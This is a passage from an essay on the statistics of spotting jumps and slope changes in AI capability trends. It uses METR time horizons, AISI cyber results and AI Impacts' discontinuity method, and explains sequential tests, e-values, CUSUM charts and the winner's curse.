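The extra 1 is there because individual AI models scatter around the line even when we know the line exactly. With more data, the width of the confidence interval shrinks towards zero, while the prediction interval never gets much narrower than 2s on either side. Many charts shade only the confidence interval, so ordinary AI models fall outside the band and readers mistake them for jumps.

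If the evaluator measured the new AI model less precisely than the older ones, the interval has to be wider still. With m as the standard error of the new measurement, the half-width becomes

q · √(s² · (1 + 1/n + (t\* − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²) + m²)

This slightly overstates the uncertainty, because s already includes some of the measurement error in the older points. Asking how surprising the result is makes sense only after this step.

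### Claude Mythos Preview against the old trend

*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) lists METR's time horizons for AI models as they stood after the March correction. Twelve of the models set a record between May 2024 (GPT-4o) and February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6). A straight line fitted to the logarithms of their time horizons gives a doubling time of 105 days, with s = 0.34 doublings. The fit leaves out Mythos Preview, which would have moved the line about a quarter of the way towards its own score.

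Release dates should be checked before extending the trend line. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and published the system card for Mythos Preview 61 days later, on 7 April. METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, 92 days after Opus 4.6 was released. A rise from 12 to 16 hours is 0.42 doublings, which gives a doubling time of 147 days if measured over 61 days and 222 days if measured over 92. The long-run doubling time falls between these two figures, so using METR's date instead of Anthropic's would make progress look slower than the trend rather than faster.

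The line reaches 14.2 hours on 7 April. METR's interval for Mythos Preview is 8.5 to 55 hours, which gives a standard error m of about 0.69 doublings.

| 95% interval around 14.2 hours | Range |
|---|---|
| Confidence interval for the line | 10.5 to 19 hours |
| Prediction interval for a new AI model | 7.7 to 26 hours |
| Prediction interval with the error of this measurement | 4.2 to 48 hours |

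The 16-hour estimate is inside all three ranges. Mythos Preview would have needed a time horizon above 48 hours to fall outside the last one. That is three times the suite's 16-hour limit, so the suite could not have produced a reliable estimate high enough to be surprising.

METR's own interval for Mythos Preview leads to the same conclusion. It runs from half a doubling below the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 2.2 doublings above it. Mythos Preview may have been no better than Opus 4.6 on these tasks, followed the old trend, or improved on Opus 4.6 by more than two doublings.

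A lower bound is also limited evidence of a leap. If the old trend still held, the chance of a reading of at least 16 hours would be about 41%. With a huge leap, it would be close to 100%. The likelihood ratio for a leap over the old trend is therefore at most 1/0.41, or about 2.4, however large the leap.

### Jumps measured in years of progress

A forecaster can also describe a jump by how many years early it came. The research group AI Impacts used this approach to look for jumps in the history of technology. In an example from its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The rise of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old pace. Only five years have passed, so the invention is a 95-year discontinuity.

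The group calls a discontinuity substantial if it equals at least 10 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least 100. Its researchers also judged whether each discontinuity was robust, meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend. A result can be far ahead of the best guess based on earlier data and still be unsurprising if those data were sparse or erratic.

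The size of a jump depends on the earlier trend. If the measure in the example had been rising by four units a year instead of two, the same invention would be 45 years early. A real case is the SS Great Eastern, a civilian ship far larger than the warships before it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

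Of the 38 trends the researchers examined, 20 had at least one substantial discontinuity and 15 had at least one large one. Only ten events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust. Nuclear weapons were one of the clearest cases, with a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive. In AI, the researchers found no discontinuity of more than ten years in chess program ratings from 1984 to 2018. The image-recognition system AlexNet, often described as a breakthrough, didn't reach ten years either, though they had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

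AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these numbers are not a base rate for technology in general. The group describes its results as a loose upper bound.

Days are a more useful unit than years for Mythos Preview, so the table shows how many days ahead of schedule it was, starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. It covers METR's estimate and both ends of the interval.

| Time horizon of Mythos Preview | Doubling every 196.5 days | Every 130.8 days | Every 88.6 days |
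|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | −159 days | −126 days | −105 days |
| 16 hours | +21 days | −7 days | −24 days |
| 55 hours | +371 days | +226 days | +134 days |

Even the most favourable combination is only about a year ahead of the trend, while AI Impacts' lowest threshold is ten years. On a trend that doubles every 196.5 days, ten years of progress would multiply the time horizon by about 400,000. Almost any jump that matters to an AI forecaster would fall below thresholds chosen for ships and bridges, so a forecaster might use six months instead.

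The method is also sensitive to noise because it measures progress from the previous data point. Any error in that point directly affects the result. If the value for Opus 4.6 was too high, a real jump at Mythos Preview would look smaller than it was. The new result's distance from a fitted line is less sensitive to any one earlier measurement.

### What the next AI models would show

Even a precise score would leave the cause open. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, lists four explanations for the strong results of Mythos Preview on other benchmarks:

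- The score may be a fluke, or Anthropic may only have caught up with its competitors.
- Anthropic may have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it can't repeat. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger AI model.
- AI models may be learning general skills of planning and correcting errors, which would help them with ever longer tasks.
- AI may already be making Anthropic's researchers much faster.

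A single large increase in compute would produce a level shift, while the last two explanations would produce a break or a curve. Todd thought the fluke and compute explanations were the most plausible, and wanted to see whether the next one or two major releases were also above the trend.

Suppose the old pace was two doublings a year and a new AI model scores one doubling above the trend line. Three more records follow, three months apart. In this example, a break in the trend would mean that the pace rose to four doublings a year six months before the surprising score.

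| Reading | Next record | Second record | Third record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | on the old line | on the old line | on the old line |
| Level shift | 1 doubling above | 1 above | 1 above |
| Break | 1.5 doublings above | 2 above | 2.5 above |

If scores scatter by 0.5 doublings, the next record typically gives a likelihood ratio of about 7 between an outlier and a level shift, but only 1.6 between a level shift and a break in slope. After two records, the ratios are about 55 and 12. A forecaster can therefore rule out an outlier fairly soon but needs at least two more records to learn whether the slope has changed. AI Impacts follows a similar rule, keeping the old rate after one discontinuity and starting a new trend only after two in a row.

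The ratios assume that the errors are independent and that we know the old trend exactly. Both assumptions lead us to a conclusion too early. For example, if a company's AI models are all unusually good at a few tasks in the suite, its next releases will also score high, and a quirk of the tasks will look like a level shift.

The size of a jump is a poor guide to how fast progress will be afterward. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft beat the airspeed record by a margin that AI Impacts counts as a modest 19 years of progress, yet the record then rose about eight times as fast as before. A new superconducting material in 1987 was 140 years ahead of the previous trend, and progress then became about fourteen times as fast.

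METR's study supplied some of the later data points for Anthropic, including three unreleased AI models that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the company's recent pace at 1.7 times the earlier one. Infobae reports that METR's figure rose to 1.9 because it added newer models. If Mythos Preview had been only a one-time jump, followed by progress at the earlier pace, the newer models would have pulled the figure down towards 1.

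The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but its direction favours a break. METR was also confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. This counts against Todd's compute explanation for the year as a whole, but doesn't rule out an extra step at Mythos Preview.

### Two AI models above the UK institute's trend

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced the same problem with two AI models at once. It measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends.

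AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, left open whether the two AI models were an isolated departure from the existing trend or the start of a new, faster one.

Only six tasks in the suite take a human expert eight hours or more, and AISI had few measured human times for them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 always solved five. Because the models almost never failed, AISI could tell that both were above the old trend lines but not by how much. A lucky test run is an unlikely explanation, since two models from different companies did well, but any error that comes from those six tasks would affect both results.

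AISI also checked how much its February trend depended on any single AI model. Leaving out any one model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The trend was therefore fairly stable, but this check, like a confidence interval, does not measure how far a new model might fall from it.

A jump can also be hard to see from a fitted trend's doubling time, because one new result may barely change it. When AISI analysed METR's 80% time horizons since late 2024, it got a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it.

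Other researchers had found a similar speed-up with their own tests. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a study that Lyptus Research carried out with ten security professionals. The study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. This supports AISI's finding that cyber progress sped up before Mythos Preview, but it isn't evidence about later progress, because the newest AI models on the study's chart were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex.

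AISI's language became firmer as results came in. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described the April results as among the largest cyber jumps the institute had seen. On 1 December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as seeing "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down".

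The December result makes it hard to dismiss the April scores as a fluke. It is much weaker evidence about the slope of the trend, because a single network gives only a pass or a fail. To tell a one-time jump from a change in slope, AISI would need tasks of a range of lengths that the newest AI models still sometimes fail.

### Predicting the score from other benchmarks

While waiting for more releases, a forecaster can check whether the AI model also stands out on other benchmarks. If only one benchmark shows a jump, luck or the choice of tasks is a likely cause.

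In December 2025, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. One forum user calculated that this was 4.5 months ahead of schedule, assuming that Anthropic's larger Opus models improve at the same rate as its Sonnet models. On the same assumption, the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was only 1.3 months ahead, its score on a programming benchmark was on schedule, and its 80% time horizon from METR was a month behind. The user concluded that a 50% time horizon of 190 to 210 minutes was more realistic.

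METR's later estimates did not fall that far. The corrected one is 293 minutes, with an interval of 161 to 639 minutes. The user's range is still inside that interval, so the later estimates don't settle who was right.

A more systematic approach is to fit a line relating AI models' general capability scores to the logarithms of their time horizons, then use it to predict a new model's time horizon. In February 2026, another forecaster did this for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex before seeing METR's results, using ten benchmarks and eight earlier models. The method predicted a much longer time horizon for Opus 4.6, mainly because Opus 4.6 scored high on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles.

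Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored even higher on those puzzles. The statistical model now rated ARC-AGI-2 as easier and another benchmark as harder, and its new predictions put GPT-5.3 Codex slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither AI model had changed. METR's corrected values are 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and 5.8 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex, so the extra data had moved the predicted ranking in the wrong direction. When few AI models have been tested on a benchmark, one new result can change how much capability the other models' scores on it imply.

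Donahue published a prediction for Mythos Preview on 7 April, a month before METR's result. The line through 14 AI models since o1-preview fits well (R² = 0.977) and gives about 16 hours. The 95% prediction interval is 11 to 25 hours, while the confidence interval is only 13 to 20.

Other choices gave very different predictions. Donahue's other curves gave 7.7 to 27 hours, and six individual benchmarks gave 5 to 18. Todd expected about 40 hours based on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from METR's 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and reached 87. The starting point alone makes a large difference. Donahue's line puts Opus 4.6 at 9 hours, below the 12 that METR measured. Starting from 12 hours with the same slope raises the prediction for Mythos Preview from 16 hours to 22.

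METR's "at least 16 hours" matches Donahue's central prediction, but a lower bound is also consistent with the higher predictions. Todd suggested watching the 80% time horizon, which he expected to be about six hours. Six hours is within the range of METR's tasks, so this test could show whether the prediction was wrong.

All these cross-checks compare benchmarks with other benchmarks, so they can expose an odd score but not a bias that the benchmarks share. Data from real work provide a more independent check. Naam finds that from June to October 2026, the length of internal research tasks that OpenAI's models complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

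## Looking again after every release

Forecasters update their charts whenever a strong AI model comes out, and many then rerun a significance test on the longer series. An ordinary test assumes the researcher fixed the number of observations beforehand. Nobody fixes the number of AI models in advance, so the p-value can be misleading even if every score is exact.

### Six coin flips and two plans

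Yudkowsky uses the example of a coin that lands heads five times and then tails to show that a p-value depends on what the experimenter planned to do.

Suppose a coin lands heads five times and then tails. If the plan was to flip it six times, a result at least this favourable to heads means five or six heads. A fair coin does that in 7 of the 64 equally likely sequences, so the p-value is 0.11, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. But if the plan was to stop at the first tail, a result at least this favourable means the coin started with five heads in a row. A fair coin does that once in 32 tries on average, so the same six flips have a p-value of 0.03, which is significant.

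Whatever the plan, the sequence HHHHHT has probability f⁵ · (1 − f), where *f* is the coin's probability of heads. The sequence is 4.3 times as probable with a coin that lands heads five times in six as with a fair coin. If the experimenter reports only "five heads in six flips", every likelihood is six times larger, because the tail could have come on any of the six flips. The factor of six cancels in the ratio.

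The blog post *Eliezer’s example on Bayesian statistics is wr… oops!* began as an attempt to prove this wrong. Its author reasoned that an experimenter who stops at the first tail rarely reaches a sixth flip, so seeing HHHHHT should mean something different. The author changed their mind after working through the algebra. The two plans give different probabilities to sequences that didn't occur, such as HTHTTH, but those probabilities don't enter the likelihood ratio.

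### The likelihood principle and the objection to it

The likelihood principle generalises this example. Under this principle, results from two experiments support the same conclusions about an unknown quantity if their likelihoods differ only by a constant factor. A forecaster who accepts this can ignore the experimenter's plan for when to stop. Anscombe (1963) argued in *Sequential Medical Trials* that researchers should interpret medical data this way rather than by the error rates of Neyman and Pearson.

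Mayo (2013), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, describes the case that critics of the principle find most damaging. A researcher measures something whose true value is zero, checks the average after every measurement, and stops as soon as it is 1.96 standard errors from zero. The average will always get there if the researcher continues long enough. If it takes 169 measurements, then under the likelihood principle the result means the same as if the researcher had planned 169 from the start. Frequentists judge a method by how often it misleads, so for them this ignores the most important fact, that the experiment was bound to produce a "significant" result.

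Supporters of the principle can answer with Lindley's paradox. If the rival hypothesis gives the true value a normal prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to that of a single measurement, the Bayes factor after 169 measurements favours zero by 1.9 to 1, even though the result is significant.

In 1962, the statistician Allan Birnbaum tried to derive the likelihood principle from assumptions that frequentists accept. One assumption was that if a coin flip decides which of two scales you use, you should judge the reading by the precision of the scale you actually used. Mayo argues that the derivation fails because it treats a result both as coming from a known experiment and as coming from a mixture of two. Dawid (2014) replies in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* that she has misread Birnbaum's assumption.

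Birnbaum himself later turned against the principle. According to Mayo's *Rejoinder* (2014), he objected that it allows interpretations that are very likely to be seriously misleading. In the end he accepted it only for comparing two exact hypotheses chosen beforehand, the case in which the harm from repeated looking is mathematically limited.

### What retesting costs

Clinical trial researchers have faced this problem for decades, because they can't ethically wait for the last patient before looking at the results. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* traces the solution through a 1969 paper by Armitage, McPherson and Rowe and McPherson's simpler 1974 treatment. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the chance of at least one false alarm when researchers repeatedly test accumulating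 data at the 5% level, and the stricter level for each test that brings the total chance back to 5%.

| Number of tests | Chance of a false alarm at the 5% level | Level per test for a total of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

When there is no real change, ten tests at the 5% significance level have a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive. That is lower than the 40% for ten independent tests because each test reuses the data from the one before. The chance of a false positive keeps rising with more tests, to 53% after 1,000, and approaches 100% if the testing never stops.

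Each time an AI model sets a record, forecasters can test again for a change in the trend. Twelve models set a record on METR's chart between May 2024 and February 2026. A forecaster who tested at the 5% level after each one would have had roughly a 20% chance of announcing a change even if the trend had stayed the same. Searching for the best break date each time would raise that chance further.

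Pocock illustrates the stricter levels with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, which he analysed as if the researchers had planned five looks. At the last look, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one combination and 23 of 67 to the other, with a p-value of about 0.04. That would be significant in a trial with a single analysis, but with five looks the p-value must be below 0.0158. Pocock called the difference interesting but inconclusive.

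The significance level can also vary from one look to the next. The O'Brien-Fleming rule sets a very strict threshold at first and loosens it with each look. The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives the thresholds for five looks as 0.000005, 0.0013, 0.0085, 0.0228 and 0.0417. The last is close to 0.05, so a trial that runs to its end loses little by having looked earlier.

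Stopping at the first significant result also exaggerates the size of the effect. In a simulation in the same chapter, the true difference between two treatments was 0.35 and researchers could check the data up to ten times. Trials that reached significance estimated a difference of 0.53 on average, because a lucky run of data makes a trial stop early. Similarly, a forecaster who announces a speed-up as soon as a test allows it will probably overstate the new pace, so the estimate should also include results from later AI models.

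Both sets of thresholds require the researcher to fix the number of looks in advance. This is hard to do for METR's chart because, unlike a clinical trial, it has no planned end, and new AI models can be added as they are released.

### Why a rival fixed in advance is protected

A likelihood ratio against a fixed rival hypothesis needs no such limit. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the ratio ever reaches *k* is at most 1/k, however often the forecaster looks. In the four-step argument for this, p₀(x) and p₁(x) are the probabilities of the next result x under the null hypothesis and the rival.

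1. Each new result multiplies the ratio by p₁(x) / p₀(x). If the null hypothesis is true, the expected value of this factor is Σ p₀(x) · p₁(x) / p₀(x) = Σ p₁(x), which is 1 because the rival's probabilities add up to 1.
2. The ratio starts at 1, and its expected value after the next result always equals its present value. It behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game.
3. A gambler can't beat a fair game by choosing when to leave. If the forecaster stops when the ratio reaches *k*, or after *n* results at the latest, the expected ratio at that moment is still 1. *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (2023) takes this step from a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob.
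4. The ratio is never negative. If it reaches *k* with probability P, its expected value is at least k · P. So k · P is at most 1, and P is at most 1/k. This holds for every *n*, so it also holds without a time limit.

To illustrate the second step, suppose we test the hypothesis that a coin is fair against the rival hypothesis that it lands heads 75% of the time. Heads multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and tails by 0.5. If the coin is fair, the four equally likely ratios after two flips are 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, and their average is 1.

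The bound is called Ville's inequality, and *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces it to Ville's 1939 work. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) illustrates it with a series of fair bets, in which the chance of ever doubling your money is at most one half.

Yudkowsky describes a computer simulation of this kind of cheating. Each run flipped a fair coin up to 300 times and checked after each flip whether the likelihood ratio in favour of a coin with 55% heads had reached 20. It did in 1.4% of runs, well within the 5% limit. The figure is that low partly because the runs stopped at 300 flips, and with unlimited flips it would rise to nearly 5%.

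A commenter on the "oops" post objects that 5% isn't zero. If a regulator approves any drug that reaches a ratio of 10, a company can design its experiment to have up to a 10% chance of getting a useless drug approved. The bound limits this manipulation but does not eliminate it, and it is useful in practice because the regulator knows the worst case without knowing how often the company looked.

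### Where the protection ends

The bound fails if the forecaster refits the rival after seeing each result. The rival then always has the doubling time that best fits the data, so its ratio over the old trend exceeds 6.8 whenever the p-value is below 0.05. If the bound applied, that would happen at most 15% of the time. But by Pocock's figures for the 5% level, it happens 19% of the time with ten looks and 37% with a hundred, and with enough looks the refitted ratio will pass any threshold.

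If the rival hypothesis depends on x, the argument fails at its first step, because the probabilities p₁(x) come from a different hypothesis for each result and can add up to more than 1. The ratio then tends to grow even if the null hypothesis is true, unlike money in a fair game. The same commenter notes that Yudkowsky's simulation fixed the rival at 55%, and that someone free to pick 52% or 60% after seeing the results would find large ratios more often.

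Forecasters rarely know the exact size of a speed-up in advance, but they can test several rival hypotheses together with a Bayes factor, which averages the rivals' likelihood ratios using weights fixed beforehand. Each ratio has an expected value of 1 under the null hypothesis, so the weighted average does too. Forecasters can also refit a rival between releases, as long as they fit each version only to earlier AI models and make its prediction before the next score arrives.

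The old trend is a further difficulty because forecasters have to estimate its slope as well. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, give a general solution called universal inference:

U = (weighted average of the likelihood over all rivals) / (highest likelihood under any version of the null hypothesis)

The forecaster refits the old trend, which is the null hypothesis, to all the data, including the newest AI model, but fixes the weights of the rival hypotheses in advance. Refitting the old trend can't raise the ratio, so the 1/k bound still holds. However, it weakens the evidence when progress really has sped up.

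### A running product over four releases

Suppose a forecaster declares in advance that the doubling time fell from 196.5 to 130.8 days on a certain date. New AI models should then pull away from the old line by 0.93 doublings a year. Assume that the old line is known, that scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation *s* of 0.5 doublings, and that the errors are independent. If the rival predicts a score δ doublings above the old line, and the AI model scores r doublings above it, the ratio is multiplied by

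exp((δ · r − δ²/2) / s²)

The table follows four invented releases, three months apart.

| Months since the change | Rival's prediction above the old line (doublings) | Measured (doublings) | Factor | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 1.9 | 5.5 |

The AI model released at six months is closer to the old trend than to the faster one, so it lowers the product. After a year the product is 5.5, meaning the data are 5.5 times as probable under the faster trend as under the old one. If the old trend still holds, the chance that the product ever reaches 5.5 is at most 18%. A forecaster who wants to keep false alarms below 5% has to wait until the product reaches 20, which would take about three more releases if they raise it by the same average factor.

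An ordinary one-sided test on the same four AI models gives a p-value of 0.026, so a forecaster who ignored the three earlier looks would already have rejected the old trend.

When the errors are related, as they are on METR's chart, the forecaster has to calculate each prediction from the earlier scores as well as the trend. If the previous AI model scored high because of a few lucky tasks, the next one may too, and the forecaster should allow for that under both hypotheses.

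### Sequential tests, e-values and confidence sequences

Abraham Wald turned the running product into a complete decision rule, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. The researcher chooses α, the acceptable chance of a false alarm, and β, the acceptable chance of missing a real change. The rule is then:

- stop and accept the rival if the product reaches (1 − β) / α
- stop and accept the null hypothesis if it falls to β / (1 − α)
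- otherwise, wait for the next result

With α = 5% and β = 20%, the limits are 16 and 0.21. A product of 5.5 lies between them, so the forecaster should wait. The upper limit is below 20 because the rule also stops some series at the lower limit, and those can't produce a false alarm later.

Factories used Wald's test for quality control during the Second World War, but it never became common in clinical trials. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that this may be because the test can take a long time to reach a decision when the truth lies between the two hypotheses. That could easily happen with AI progress. If the rival trend has a doubling time of 88.6 days and the true doubling time is about 122 days, the truth is halfway between the two trends in doublings per year, and results from new AI models won't consistently support either.

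An e-value is a more general measure of the same kind. Ramdas and Wang define it as a statistic that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A likelihood ratio against a fixed rival and universal inference's U are both e-values. At the 5% level, the forecaster rejects the null hypothesis when the e-value reaches 20. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) calls this threshold potentially crude and shows that a lower one is enough if the forecaster commits to a maximum number of looks, though they can still stop earlier.

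Repeated looking also affects confidence intervals. Each ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so a forecaster who draws a new one after every release will sooner or later draw one that misses. A confidence sequence is a series of wider intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value after every release at once. For the average of *n* independent measurements with standard deviation σ, one version is

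average ± σ · √((n + 1) · (2 · ln(1/α) + ln(n + 1))) / n

Suppose ten AI models have come out since a suspected level shift, with scores that scatter by 0.5 doublings. The ordinary interval for the size of the shift extends 0.31 doublings on either side of the estimate, and the confidence sequence extends 0.48. With four to twenty releases, the confidence sequence is a little under 60% wider than the ordinary interval.

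All these guarantees assume that the forecaster describes the measurements correctly. Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, adds that Ville's inequality does not by itself permit someone to change the later experiment. METR changed its experiment in 2026 by switching to new sets of tasks. A forecaster with a running product from the old tasks would need to predict scores on the new tasks before multiplying further.

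### When the change could come at any time

If nobody knows when a change might come, the running product can be slow to detect it, because earlier evidence against a change offsets later evidence for one. Suppose the old trend continues for six releases, and each multiplies the product by 0.7. The product falls to 0.12. If progress then speeds up and the next four releases bring factors of 1.4, 0.8, 2.6 and 1.9, the product is still only 0.65.

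A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, avoids this by never letting the score fall below zero:

S_new = max(0, S_old + ln(factor))

The forecaster raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold *h*. In the example, S stays at zero during the six quiet releases and then goes to 0.34, 0.11, 1.07 and 1.71. The last value corresponds to a ratio of 5.5, the same as if the count had started on the right date.

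This simple form works for a level shift, where the rival's prediction is the same no matter when the shift happened. For a change of slope, the prediction depends on the starting date, so the forecaster keeps a separate running product for each possible date and watches the largest.

Restarting the chart at zero removes the 1/k bound, because a chart that runs forever will eventually give a false alarm. The forecaster can control only how often false alarms happen. If the old trend continues, the average wait for one is at least e^h releases. With h = 3, that is 20 releases, or about three years at the rate AI models set records on METR's chart in 2024 and 2025.

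Bayesian online change detection replaces the alarm with a probability. For every possible number r of releases since the last change, it keeps a weight w(r). Before each new score x there is a chance *c* that the trend changes, so the weights become

- no change: w_new(r + 1) = (1 − c) · w(r) · p(x | data since the last change)
- change: w_new(0) = c · p(x | a new trend)

The forecaster then divides all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.

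With only one possible change, and the same factor whenever it happened, the calculation fits in one line. If q is the current probability that the trend has changed, then after the next release

odds of a change = factor × (q + (1 − q) · c) / ((1 − q) · (1 − c))

Starting from q = 0 with c = 5%, the factors 1.4, 0.8, 2.6 and 1.9 raise the probability of a change to 7%, 9%, 30% and then 49%. With c = 2%, the final probability is 26%. A forecaster therefore has to justify a view about how often trends change, because there are too few AI models for the data to show that the view is wrong. But the forecaster gets a probability to use directly in a forecast, whereas a CUSUM chart shows only whether the alarm has been triggered.

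### False alarms against delay

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a later warning. The table again uses the running product with a fixed rival and one release every three months. It shows the chance that the product is above the threshold if the doubling time really did fall to 130.8 days.

| Threshold | Highest chance of ever giving a false alarm | Above it after 9 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
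|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 48% | 74% | 97% |
| 20 | 5% | 20% | 54% | 94% |
| 100 | 1% | 4% | 30% | 88% |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 100 cuts the risk of a false alarm to a fifth, but adds a few months to the delay in detecting a real change. These delays are optimistic, because the forecaster in the example guessed the date and size of the change correctly.

A CUSUM chart has a similar trade-off. Suppose the level shifts up by half a doubling and scores scatter around it by half a doubling. Each release after the shift adds 0.5 to S on average, so S takes about six releases to reach a threshold of 3. Doubling the threshold to 6 roughly doubles that delay but raises the guaranteed minimum average wait for a false alarm from 20 releases to 400.

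The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. If someone only rechecks the newest scores, a threshold of 5 is reasonable, since a false alarm wastes a few days' work. A government that would change its rules for AI companies might want a threshold of 100. It could also start preparing at 5 and change the rules at 100.

### When the timing itself is evidence

Under the likelihood principle, a forecaster can ignore the stopping rule only if the decision to stop depended entirely on data the forecaster has. That is true of the coin, but AI developers decide when to release their models, and they can base that decision on things they know about the models that outsiders don't.

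Suppose a company releases a new AI model whenever its best internal one is a doubling ahead of the last release. Every release then brings one doubling, whether progress is fast or slow, but releases come about 197 days apart on the slow trend and 131 on the fast one. If 170 days pass without a release, that is already evidence for the slow trend, and a forecaster who updates only when a new model appears will miss it. But a quiet period can also mean the company is holding back a finished model, for example because of safety tests, so the forecaster should give less weight to a gap whose cause is unknown.

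Looking only after releases can also distort the measured pace of progress. Suppose a new record comes every six months and is always double the last, so the true rate is two doublings a year. On the day of a release, the record has risen by two doublings over the past ten months, a rate of 2.4 a year. A day earlier, it had risen by only one doubling over the previous ten months, a rate of 1.2 a year. A forecaster can avoid this distortion by measuring from one release to another.

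If an evaluator keeps adding test runs until a new AI model passes the old record and then stops, the average score will be too high, for the same reason that clinical trials that stop early exaggerate a drug's effect. Rechecking only surprisingly high scores biases scores downward, because it corrects errors that raise a score but misses those that lower it. Evaluators should therefore fix the number of runs and the rule for rechecking before they see the first result, and publish both with the score.

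METR's study of Anthropic reduced the company's influence by including three AI models it had not released. Forecasters without such access can at least choose their own dates for testing the trend. If they test it on the first day of every quarter, regardless of what has been released, they can count quarters without releases as data too.

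## How the choice of AI models, benchmarks and analyses misleads

Choosing test dates in advance stops release dates from influencing an analysis, but the results can still influence which AI models a chart includes, which benchmarks an evaluator tests them on, and which of many possible analyses a forecaster uses. If the results influence any of these choices, the chart shows a selection effect as well as progress.

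### Record-breakers are partly lucky

A frontier series keeps an AI model only if it scored higher than all earlier ones. Luck helps a model do that, so the scores in the series are too high on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize.

Suppose two AI models have the same true time horizon, and an evaluator measures each with an independent, normally distributed error. On average, the higher score is 0.56 standard deviations above the true level. With ten such models, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard deviations above it. The table converts these figures to doublings, for a standard error of 0.5 doublings.

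| Equally able AI models | Best score (standard deviations above the true level) | Inflation if errors are independent (doublings) | Inflation if errors have a correlation of 0.5 (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.54 |

If developers go from releasing two such AI models a quarter to releasing ten, the line through each quarter's best score rises by about half a doubling, even if progress is no faster. The rise happens only once, so it looks like a level shift. But someone who measured the pace over the year of the change would get 2.35 doublings instead of 1.86, or a doubling time of 155 days instead of 196.5.

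Errors that all the AI models share don't add to this inflation. If the tasks are too easy for AI, every score rises by the same amount *c*. The highest total error is then *c* plus the highest independent error, so *c* doesn't help one model beat another. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the independent part is only 0.35 doublings, and going from two models to ten adds about a third of a doubling to the inflation.

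Real differences in ability reduce the inflation further. If one of two AI models is truly one doubling ahead, luck rarely changes their order, so the expected inflation with independent errors falls from 0.28 doublings to 0.10.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the winner's curse on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. Their snapshot had 173 entries, each an AI model with its agent software. Two entries shared first place with 79.2%, both using Claude Opus 4.5 with different software. To estimate how much luck was in that score, the researchers:

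1. drew 268 tasks at random, with replacement, and ranked all the entries on them
2. recorded how far the winner's score on the draw exceeded its own score on all 500 tasks
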